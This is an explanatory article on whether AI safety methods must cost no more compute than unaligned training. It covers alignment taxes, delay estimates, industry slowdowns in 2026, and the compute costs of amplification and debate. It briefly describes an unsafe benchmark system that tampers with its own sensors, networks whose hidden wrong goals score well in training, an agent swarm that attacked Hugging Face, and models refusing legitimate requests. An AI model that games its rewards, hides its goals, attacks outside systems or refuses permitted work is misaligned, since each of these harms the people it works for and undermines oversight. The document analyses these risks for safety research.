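# The compute competitiveness requirement: must a safety method cost no more than ordinary training?

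## What the requirement compares and how strict it can be

The compute competitiveness requirement is a test that some AI alignment researchers apply to proposed safety methods. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. A method passes the test if a developer can use it without much more computation than it would take to build an equally capable system with no regard for safety. A method that fails may still produce a safe system, but it takes too much computation to do so. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), stated the requirement in early 2017, and ARC has since tried to make it mathematically precise for one kind of safety method, the explanation of trained models. The reasons for the requirement mostly concern competition between developers. Authors differ on how much is "much more" and on what counts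 toward the comparison.

### Training a model, running it and overseeing it

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The usual way to set them is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures the error in the outputs, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce that error, and moves each one a small step in that direction. It repeats this with batch after batch.

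Running the model once on one input is called a forward pass. Training on an example takes more compute because it also requires a backward pass through the network to work out which way to adjust the model's weights. As a rule of thumb, the two passes together take about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone.

Researchers measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, a typical language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a forward pass, and about 6 in training. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. Running the trained model takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so it has to process about 50 trillion tokens before running it has used as much compute as training it did.

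The developer pays for training once and for running the system every time someone uses it, and a safety method can add to either cost. Suppose training costs C and running the system over its lifetime costs 3C. A method that doubles the training cost then raises the total by 25%, while one that doubles the running cost raises it by 75%.

Much of what safety methods add is oversight, meaning any process that judges a model's outputs or inner workings to train or check it. The judge can be a person who rates answers, a second model that rates them instead, or a tool that inspects the parameters for signs of deception. When a machine does the judging, oversight uses FLOP like everything else.

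### The unaligned benchmark

A claim that a safety method uses too much compute needs a baseline. Christiano uses the unaligned benchmark, which is the most capable system that someone could build with the same resources if they ignored safety. His slides *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) outline the idea by comparing two systems built from the same ingredients, meaning whatever methods the field has at the time. The "aligned analog" has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the "benchmark AI", and has to stay so as the ingredients improve. Christiano notes that this poses a different problem for each possible AI.

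He keeps a few specific algorithms in mind as benchmarks, and in March 2018 he described one of them in detail. It trains several components in parallel. A policy picks actions, and a value function predicts how well things will turn out. Both learn roughly as they do in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, where a search through possible sequences of moves finds a better action than the policy would have picked, and the policy learns to predict that action. A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe after each action. A reward function learns from people, who score the most promising sequences of actions and predicted observations.

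Christiano thinks it plausible that such a system, with powerful enough networks, could decisively outcompete humans, but he also thinks it unsafe. The search looks for sequences that seem good to the people scoring them, and tampering with the sensors may be an easier way to produce such a sequence than improving the world. Training may also produce networks that have the wrong goals but have scored well on every example so far. The system is still a useful baseline because its parts are explicit, so anyone who proposes a safe variant can say what extra compute it needs for each part, for instance for a slower reward function or a longer search.

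The requirement compares a safe system with the best alternative, which is not always the same system without its safety component. A method might add no computation but forbid reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives rewards. If reinforcement learning produces much stronger systems for the same money, a developer who follows this method falls short of the best alternative despite using no extra computation. Christiano's fuller statement of February 2017 covers this case. He asked for aligned systems as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means, with no additional engineering for each new domain, not too much more data or computation, and no restriction on which techniques a developer may use.

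The same logic can favour a safety method. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers training an agent by reinforcement learning in a complicated environment designed to reward honesty and cooperation. This could take far more compute than training a language model on text. But Hubinger points out that if language modelling alone cannot produce anything powerful, its lower compute use does not matter, because developers would not get the system they want.

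Matching benchmarks one at a time leaves a gap. Suppose two research projects each have a way to make their system safe with little extra compute. Someone could still combine intermediate products of both into a third, more efficient system for which no such method exists. A safety method that works across a wide range of techniques is less exposed to this problem than one fitted to a single design, though it is hard to see how anyone could rule the problem out in advance.

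The alignment tax is the extra compute the safe system needs, as a share of the benchmark's compute, so a tax of 100% doubles the compute. An introductory article on the Alignment Forum by markovial and Dakara describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment sacrifices no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. The writers expect the actual tax to lie in between. Christiano observes that safety by itself is easy to get, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead. Hubinger likewise rejects doing nothing as a proposal, because it leaves the world no better off than it would have been by default.

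### Which costs count

Hubinger calls competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and splits it in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

A proposal can pass one test and fail the other. In imitative amplification, one of the schemes Hubinger reviews, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers of that pair, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, the model imitates an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Training it may take a manageable amount of compute for tasks that consist mainly of thinking. But if some of those tasks need insights that no such tree can reproduce, the finished system will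 fall short however much compute is used to train it.

Performance and training compute may not be separate dimensions. If a developer could always improve performance by training for longer or training a larger model, then a system that performs too poorly would be one trained with too little compute, and a single number could cover both. Individual models tend to level off with more training, which counts against this reduction, but families of successively larger models have kept improving, which counts in its favour. Even if a single number could cover both, compute used once in training would still differ from compute used every time the system runs.

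Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divides competitiveness differently, into performance, cost and date. Cost covers building and operating the system, and date is how soon the system can exist compared with its rivals. Date matters most if the first project past some threshold improves so quickly that it gains control of events. In that scenario, Kokotajlo says, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer.

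In the comments on *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, which are also on GreaterWrong, Kokotajlo and a commenter disagree about building and operating costs. Kokotajlo expects the cost of creating a system to matter much more for control of the future than the cost of operating it. The commenter argues that a developer can bear a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, and gives the example of a system that still needs human approval long after deployment. Who is right depends partly on how heavily people use the system. In the example of the 10^12-parameter model, running costs overtake training costs after 50 trillion tokens, so a system that processes far fewer has little running cost for a safety method to multiply.

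In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes three taxes a developer can face when aligning a model: performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax exists when the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one on some capability. Development taxes are the resources the developer uses to align the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time from the end of the first, general stage of training until the model is aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

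Leike also proposes a way to express lost performance as extra computation. If an unaligned model reaches performance Z on some capability and the aligned model needs T% more computation at each use to match it, the tax is T%. A model that has to produce two answers every time, so that the better one can be kept, has a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that has to produce four answers on 10% of its tasks. He puts its tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30%, because using four times the computation on a tenth of the tasks and the ordinary amount on the rest adds up to 130% of the original computation.

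The conversion assumes that more computation can recover the lost performance, which is sometimes false. For example, Leike counts refusing legitimate requests as a possible performance tax, but if a model reliably refuses a request, running it four times will not help.

How much a tax matters also depends on what it is a share of. Leike imagines AI systems that do the alignment research needed for the next generation of AI, at 1% of that generation's development cost. A 1,000% tax on these research systems would raise the cost of their work to 11% of the development cost. The same tax would ruin a commercial product, but here it adds only ten percentage points, provided that the next generation does not inherit a similar tax.

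The discussion below mainly concerns the compute that a safety method adds to training. It leaves out researchers' time and delay, which also matter but aren't measured in FLOP. A method that needs little compute may still take a long time to get right. Of these, compute is the one for which people have stated definite bounds and, in some cases, tried to prove or refute them.

### How much extra is allowed

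The strictest bound allows no extra cost. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, sets this bound if one of its conditions is read literally. The agenda proposes learning what a user wants from their feedback, in the form of a reward function, and then training an agent by reinforcement learning to earn that reward. One of its three conditions for a solution, labeled "economical", is that training aligned agents "should not face drawbacks in cost and performance" compared with other ways of training agents. According to the agenda, costs may be low because the learned reward function does most of the judging, so the user does not have to judge every interaction between the agent and its environment.

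A tax of zero is plausible in some cases. Leike reports that training a model to be more aligned has sometimes raised its scores on standard tests, which amounts to a negative tax. As a general rule, though, requiring zero tax is very demanding, because it rules out any method that adds even a little computation without improving capability.

A looser bound allows extra cost up to a fixed share of the benchmark's. In the discussion under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, one commenter prefers to combine cost and performance in one phrase, "competitive with X% overhead", since developers can usually trade one for the other. Another comment says the aim for iterated amplification, the family of schemes that includes imitative amplification, is to come within about 10% of the benchmark, which "may or may not be possible". Kokotajlo resists using a single number because the exchange rate between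 cost and performance varies. He suggests that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a slowly changing economy, or to a hundredth in a struggle between a few powerful factions.

The same discussion describes how oversight could fit within such a bound. Much of an agent's training may go into learning how to get things done in its environment, and an overseer need not score every attempt. Let f be the fraction of attempts that the overseer judges, and let k be the compute needed for a judgement divided by the compute needed for an attempt. Oversight then adds f × k as a fraction of the compute used for the attempts. If a judgement takes ten times as much compute as an attempt, oversight adds 10% when the overseer judges one attempt in a hundred, and 1,000% when it judges them all. For this overhead to stay fixed as systems grow, f has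 to fall whenever k rises.

In February 2017, Christiano wrote that he would call an alignment strategy a success if its additional costs were "sublinear", meaning that the fraction of resources spent on alignment research and run-time overhead shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. Safety may still use more and more resources under this criterion, as long as the resources used for everything else grow faster. In a later exchange he called both linear and sublinear overhead plausible and said that his guess was sublinear. He has also named a stricter aim, a modest overhead that stays the same however capable the system or complex the problem. Development costs can stay fixed in this way. Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and says that most of the expense did not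 depend on the size of the model.

Let C be the compute used by a training run, in FLOP, and suppose that the compute used by the safety work depends only on C. Every constant in the formulas is set to 1, except the two given in the first rows of the table. The table shows the extra compute needed for runs of 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

| Cost of the safety work | Extra cost at C = 10^26 | Extra cost at C = 10^28 |
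|---|---|---|
| A constant 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 × C | 10% | 10% |
| C^0.9 | about 0.25% | about 0.16% |
| C | 100% | 100% |
| C^1.1 | about 400 times the run | about 630 times the run |

The figures for C^0.9 and C^1.1 come from subtracting exponents. For a training run of C = 10^26 FLOP, safety work that takes C^0.9 uses 10^23.4 FLOP, which is 10^−2.6 of the run, or about a quarter of one percent. Work that takes C^1.1 uses 10^28.6 FLOP, which is 10^2.6, or about 400, times the run. Raising the exponent by 0.2 therefore turns an amount of compute that a developer would hardly notice into one that nobody could supply. This is why theoretical work on the requirement focuses so much on exponents, and why ARC's version bounds how an algorithm's running time grows.

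Real methods have constant factors, however, and a large one can outweigh a good exponent. If the safety work uses 1,000 × C^0.9 FLOP, the tax at 10^26 FLOP is about 250%. The method satisfies Christiano's criterion because the tax shrinks as systems grow, but it falls to 100% only at 10^30 FLOP and to 10% only at 10^40. A small constant can also offset a bad exponent. Work that uses a ten-thousandth of C^1.1 adds about 4% at 10^26 FLOP and 6% at 10^28, so a developer with a 10% limit could accept it for both runs, although the tax grows indefinitely.

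A fixed percentage and a shrinking share are therefore separate bounds, and a method can meet either while breaking the other. The percentage matters to a developer deciding about the next training run. The shrinking share is evidence about whether a method's extra compute will remain acceptable for systems far larger than today's, but it is of little use for judging a particular run until someone has measured the constant. The claim that a method is competitive is ambiguous unless it specifies the bound.

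## Why developers may not use a method that costs too much

In February 2017, Christiano argued that a developer cannot use an uncompetitive safety method if its rivals do not. Suppose several companies have similar budgets and one adopts a method that doubles the cost of training. It gets a weaker system for the same money, and customers and investors who care about capability go elsewhere. Whether the company then drops the method to keep up or keeps it and falls behind, the most capable systems are built without it. Christiano wrote that, by default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to accept the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who want unaligned AI. He later said in an interview that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem.

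Even if nine out of ten developers pay for an expensive safety method, the tenth can still build the strongest system, provided it has comparable resources and can get away with skipping the method. A company whose unsafe product mainly hurts its own customers has a selfish reason to fix it. But an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had no dealings with the company, so a developer that skips the safety work keeps all of the savings and bears only part of the expected harm.

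Coordination could prevent this. A government could require developers to spend enough on alignment, or restrict the kinds of AI they may deploy. Christiano expected such rules to be hard to enforce within one country and even harder to enforce between countries, because a country that holds back its own AI industry risks being overtaken by a less careful one.

He expected society to be able and willing to give up some efficiency for reliably aligned AI, and he did not conclude that inefficient methods are useless. But he thought that a less efficient method would make the coordination problem harder. One reason is that the amount of extra compute determines who has to take part in an agreement to use the method. If the safe system needs 1.1 times the benchmark's compute, a developer who skips the method needs about 91% as much compute as one who uses it to get the same performance, so an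 agreement among the few largest developers might be enough. If the safe system needs ten times the compute, a developer who skips the method needs only a tenth as much. The agreement then has to bind many more developers, and each of them gains more by breaking it.

### What a tax means in months

People usually describe one developer's lead over another in months, so it helps to convert a tax into months too. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at any given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a safe system needs k times the compute of the unaligned benchmark. A developer on the same growth path can train that system once the developer's compute has grown by a factor of k, which takes ln(k) / ln(5) years. For k = 2, this is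 0.69 / 1.61 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year. The last column of the table uses 2.5-fold growth, Epoch's estimate of how fast the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing.

| Total cost, as a multiple of the benchmark's | Alignment tax | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 6× to 4× a year | Delay at 2.5× a year |
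|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 0.7 months | 0.6 to 0.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.7 | 70% | 4 months | 3.6 to 4.6 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 100% | 5 months | 4.6 to 6 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 900% | 17 months | 15 to 20 months | 30 months |
| 1,000 | 99,900% | 4.3 years | 3.9 to 5 years | 7.5 years |

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cost, even a thousandfold increase in cost delays a developer by only a few years. That is still far longer than the leads that developers have.

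One comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run or retrain without the original developer's safeguards. According to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If compute grows fivefold a year, a closed developer at the frontier could therefore use about 70% more compute for a safety method before the best open-weight models caught up. The lag differs between tasks, and Epoch found that it was about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch also gives the overall gap as 8 points on its index, which would normally take about seven months to gain, since the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year on average.

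Rivals with closed models may trail by less. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says one American AI company seldom leads another by more than a few months, and that American companies seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A three-month lead would offset about 50% extra compute for a safety method, a six-month lead about 124%, and a twelve-month lead 400%.

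These figures assume that capability depends on training compute alone, but algorithms also improve, so a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. If, for illustration, better algorithms tripled what each FLOP achieves every year, fivefold annual growth in compute would have the effect of fifteenfold growth. Doubling the compute required would then cause a delay of about three months instead of five, and a four-month lead would cover a tax of almost 150%. The open-weight lag is measured in capability, which depends on both algorithms and compute, so the table probably understates the tax that such a lead can cover. However, a developer loses part of this benefit if its safety method rules out some of the new algorithms.

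Growth is also uneven. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If these rates continued and both companies devoted the same share of their spending to training, Anthropic's training spending would rise by a third each year relative to OpenAI's, enough to offset a doubled training cost in about two and a half years. Growth may also slow for everyone. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that around 2027 runs will reach about nine months, the point beyond which lengthening them stops making economic sense. Epoch AI also points out that the leading companies may come to use so much of the world's AI compute that they can expand only about as fast as chip production does. If growth slowed, a doubled cost would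 cause a longer delay, but rivals would also have less chance to catch up, so the extra cost a leader could afford would not necessarily be smaller.

Many safety methods affect only part of training. If a method doubles the compute used in a stage that accounts for 20% of training compute, the total rises by 20% and the delay is about six weeks. A method that adds compute only when the system is run does not delay training. A rich developer may also avoid the delay by buying more chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, doubling all of it would cost about $40 billion more a year.

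### What developers accepted in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, the leading companies mostly behaved as the argument predicts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. The blogger thezvi reproduces Calvin's list of complaints, which includes this one, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

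In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed the prospect of AI systems that develop their own successors. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, it argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. OpenAI said in a report that month that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

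The companies' tone changed after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities and proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that the step Anthropic took alone lets others check its work but does not slow the company down. Amodei recommends a coordinated slowdown partly because developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage, which a developer acting alone would lose.

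OpenAI slowed down alone for a time. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, its president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in September that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He accepted that monitoring and safety cases (written arguments that a training run will be safe) have real costs and slow progress.

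Anthropic followed at the end of November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several measures the company was taking without waiting for its rivals. It postponed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

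The same conversion can turn a delay into a tax. The table gives the one-off tax that would set a developer back by as much time as each delay, at fivefold growth. One of the delays is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

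| Delay | Length | Equivalent one-off tax |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | 6% |
| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | at least 6 weeks | at least 20% |
| The wait that Amodei wants the law to require | 60 to 90 days | 30% to 49% |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | about 4 months | about 71% |
| The extra time for alignment work that Amodei hopes a slowdown would bring | 1 to 2 years | 400% to 2,400% |

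Anthropic imposes a two-week wait on itself and asks for eight to twelve weeks if its rivals must wait too. That fits Christiano's view that developers will accept some disadvantage for safety when acting alone and more when they coordinate. The delays also show that the strictest version of the argument, in which no developer accepts any disadvantage, is wrong.

It is hard to establish how much the companies gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date for pretraining or the new one. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told prospective investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also released new models in September and November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs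 Sam Altman* cites The Washington Post's observation that both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down. Delaying a release may also slow a company's progress less than the table suggests, since the company can go on using the unreleased model in its own research.

A larger difference between these delays and most of the taxes in the first table is that the delays can be temporary. A developer that postpones a run for six weeks keeps its chips, can use them for other work in the meantime, and may have more of them when the run begins. If it does not postpone the next run, it may make up the lost time. A safety method that doubles the compute needed for training does so on every run. It can cause the same initial delay as a five-month pause, but the developer then stays about five months behind where it would otherwise have been, or pays for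 twice as much training compute indefinitely.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about temporary delay, though some of the companies' measures have lasting costs. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports, and it now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei's list of costly decisions also includes aggressive filtering of requests related to biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a substantial amount. But lost sales and researchers' time are weak evidence of whether a company would double its training compute for safety, and none of these measures commits a developer to anything of that kind. The 14-day wait comes closest to a recurring burden, because it applies to each model that advances the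 frontier.

### When a large tax could be payable

A developer with a long lead could use much more compute to make its system safe without being overtaken. If compute grew fivefold each year, a developer two years ahead of everyone else could use 25 times the benchmark's compute on a safe system and still finish level with its nearest rival. In September 2026, Alberto judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. But when two companies are close together, neither has a long lead, because each can lose its place to the other within months.

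A developer also has to gain a lead before it can use one. Calvin's list attributes the remark "you can't do safety from second place" to Anthropic. If developers believe this, expecting safety to require extra resources later gives them a reason to race now. Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence on how carefully its rivals behave, but he acknowledges that its lead also accelerates the field.

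Amodei also disputes that safety is only a cost. He describes a "race to the top" in which responsible practices attract employees and sometimes customers, and rivals adopt them to compete. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's success, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. The claim is also more plausible for cheap practices. A rival has good reason to publish a report if that wins back recruits, but it would have to lose a great many recruits before it doubled its spending on training.

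Regulation would remove much of the disadvantage, because every developer under the same law would bear the same extra cost. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation shapes what the market rewards, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei now also wants a law, under which the authorities could block the training or deployment of models past certain levels of capability if their safety and security did not meet a matching standard. A developer might then have to use an expensive method to be allowed to train or deploy its model.

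The agreements so far are much weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several American AI companies signed in September 2026, encourages steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary, so a signatory can still decline to use a method that takes much more compute. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's response to Amodei's first essay was hostile, according to Alberto. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. An American law could therefore let American companies accept a tax without falling behind each other, but Chinese competition would still limit that tax to roughly 124% to 400% at the leads Amodei describes. Timing is also a problem, because political institutions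 act slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Visible danger may loosen these limits. The attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build AI convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that the extra time would be far more useful today. A worse incident could make governments and companies accept costs that they now reject. But relying on this is risky, because a catastrophe could come first, or people could draw the wrong lesson from the incident.

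The tax may also change as systems become more capable, so a single percentage can be misleading. Suppose a method adds 20% to the cost of today's models and 300% to the cost of models that can do most AI research, and those models then help find a cheaper method that adds 50%. At fivefold annual growth, the delay would be about six weeks at first, ten months at the peak and three months afterwards. A developer with a one-year lead could stay ahead even at the peak, while one with a three-month lead would need its rivals to wait. An agreement might then have to last only until the cheaper method arrived, which is much easier to ask of governments and competitors than a permanent fourfold cost. If the tax instead kept rising with capability, no fixed lead would be enough, and any agreement would have to hold for as long as developers kept building stronger systems.

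## How oversight schemes come to cost more than the model they oversee

Oversight takes more compute when the overseer needs help from AI. A person cannot quickly tell whether a plan for a transit network or a thousand-page proof is sound, so several proposals have AI systems break the problem into parts, argue about it or explain it. Each of these steps requires extra model runs, often with a model as large as the one being overseen. Whether a scheme can meet any of the bounds on the alignment tax depends on how many runs it needs, and on whether it needs them only during training or every time the model is used.

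### Amplification and the tree of questions

Amplification relies on people often being able to break a question they cannot answer into smaller ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and each of these splits again. Copies of an AI assistant answer the questions at the lowest level, and their answers are combined level by level until they settle the original question.

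Suppose every question splits into ten sub-questions, for six levels. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes, and each node takes at least one call to the assistant. If the assistant has 10^12 parameters and a call processes 1,000 tokens, a call takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP and the tree about 2.2 × 10^21. Answering 45,000 questions this way would use as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run. An unaligned model that answers each question in one call would do the same work with about a millionth of the compute, and each further level of splitting would make the ratio about ten times larger.

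Christiano and his co-authors avoid this by never building the tree. In their procedure, a person splits a training question once, and the current version of the assistant answers each sub-question in a single call. The person combines the answers, and the assistant then trains to produce the combined answer from the original question alone. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. With ten sub-questions, each example takes about 11 calls, ten to the assistant and one to combine the answers. If the second model proposes each sub-question in a separate call, the total is about 21.

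The tree grows deeper during training. One experiment gives the model a table showing where a shuffle moves each of 64 items, and asks where an item ends up after many shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles splits into two questions about 20, the second starting where the first ended. Once the model can answer for 10 shuffles in one call, it can help produce training answers for 20, and then for 40. After training, the developer discards the splitting procedure and keeps a model that answers in one call.

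The tax therefore falls on training, and it does not grow with the depth of the tree. Its size depends on how often the developer reuses each example. If a training pass takes as much compute as three forward passes and the developer uses each example once, 11 calls raise the compute per example from 3 units to 14, a tax of 367%. If the developer uses each example ten times, the same 11 calls raise it from 30 units to 41, a tax of 37%. Christiano and colleagues reused each example about ten times and made between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models per example. They report roughly twice the total computation per question and modestly more training steps.

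They compared amplification with ordinary training on known correct answers. No such answers exist for a task that nobody can judge, so the unaligned benchmark would have to be trained on something else, such as user ratings, and could need either more compute or less.

The experiments covered five small algorithmic problems, and a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person. The program had to provide between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations for each problem, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that a model can learn to split questions from far fewer examples than it needs to learn to answer them, at least where the right way to split is simple, but the experiments didn't test whether people can split real problems well.

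Replacing the tree with 11 calls also relies on three assumptions. First, the copies have to do better together than one copy does alone, though a small improvement is enough because training can build on it. Second, the training questions have to include the kinds of sub-questions that come up along the way, or the assistant will be guessing when it answers them. Third, errors must not build up too quickly. If each of ten sub-answers is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and the final answer needs all ten, it will be right about 90% of the time. If the model learns to answer with 90% accuracy, accuracy one level higher will be only about 35%. Asking each sub-question several times and taking a vote could help, but it would multiply the calls.

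The most demanding assumption is that one call to the trained model can reproduce the result of a million calls. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because the model can reach the answer in an entirely different way from the tree, and treating a problem as a whole is often far more efficient than solving it in pieces. If no shortcut exists, the trained model will fail, but so will an unaligned model of the same size, so the scheme is at no disadvantage. The scheme falls behind when the unaligned model finds a shortcut to an answer that the tree cannot reach at any size.

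Hubinger also has the person and the assistant inspect the model together from time to time during training, which adds further work. The developer chooses how many inspections to run, but the work each one takes depends on how hard a trained model is to explain.

### Debate moves the work to the debaters

Amplification needs someone to think of the right sub-questions, whereas in debate an opponent looks for the weak point. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems, both trained to win, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Irving and his co-authors hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case honesty would be the best strategy.

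Suppose a person has to choose among 1,000 holiday destinations but can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs a tree of 999 comparisons in ten levels, while debate needs only two moves. One system, Alice, names a destination, and the other, Bob, names a better one if there is one. The judge makes a single comparison, but Bob has to find the better destination, and the judge's small workload does not limit how much compute that takes.

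The main theoretical result makes the same trade. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes one statement and the judge checks it, debate can settle the questions in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob can reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of alternating statements can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move ..." ending in an easy check.

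The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computation. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with counting all the prime numbers of up to n bits. For n = 100, one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2^100 and how many below 2^99. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must also be wrong, and the other debater, Bob, picks that half. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do about a hundred additions and subtractions and test whether that number is prime. But Alice needs the true counts to answer correctly, and Bob needs them to know which half to challenge. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is roughly 10^15 for n = 100 and 10^30 for n = 200.

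Their small experiment with images of handwritten digits has a similar imbalance. Two players saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing six pixels between them to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. To choose each pixel, a player searched through 10,000 possible continuations and scored each with the judge model, so one game took 60,000 runs of the judge. The experimenters played 27 games per image, to let the liar pick the best of nine false digits and to reduce noise, which brought the total to about 1.6 million runs per image. Trained players could avoid most of this search, but training them would also take compute.

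Much of the extra computation can be avoided when people use the system. According to Irving and colleagues, a trained debater can then state its answer without a debate. Debate also places no restriction on the systems' internal structure, which they consider important if safe methods are to compete with unsafe ones. They do worry that a model may need more capacity to argue for an answer than to find one, but they point out that ordinary training often uses auxiliary networks too, and that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. They also suggest that people may not want answers that nobody can explain, though this would justify the extra capacity rather than reduce it.

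### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

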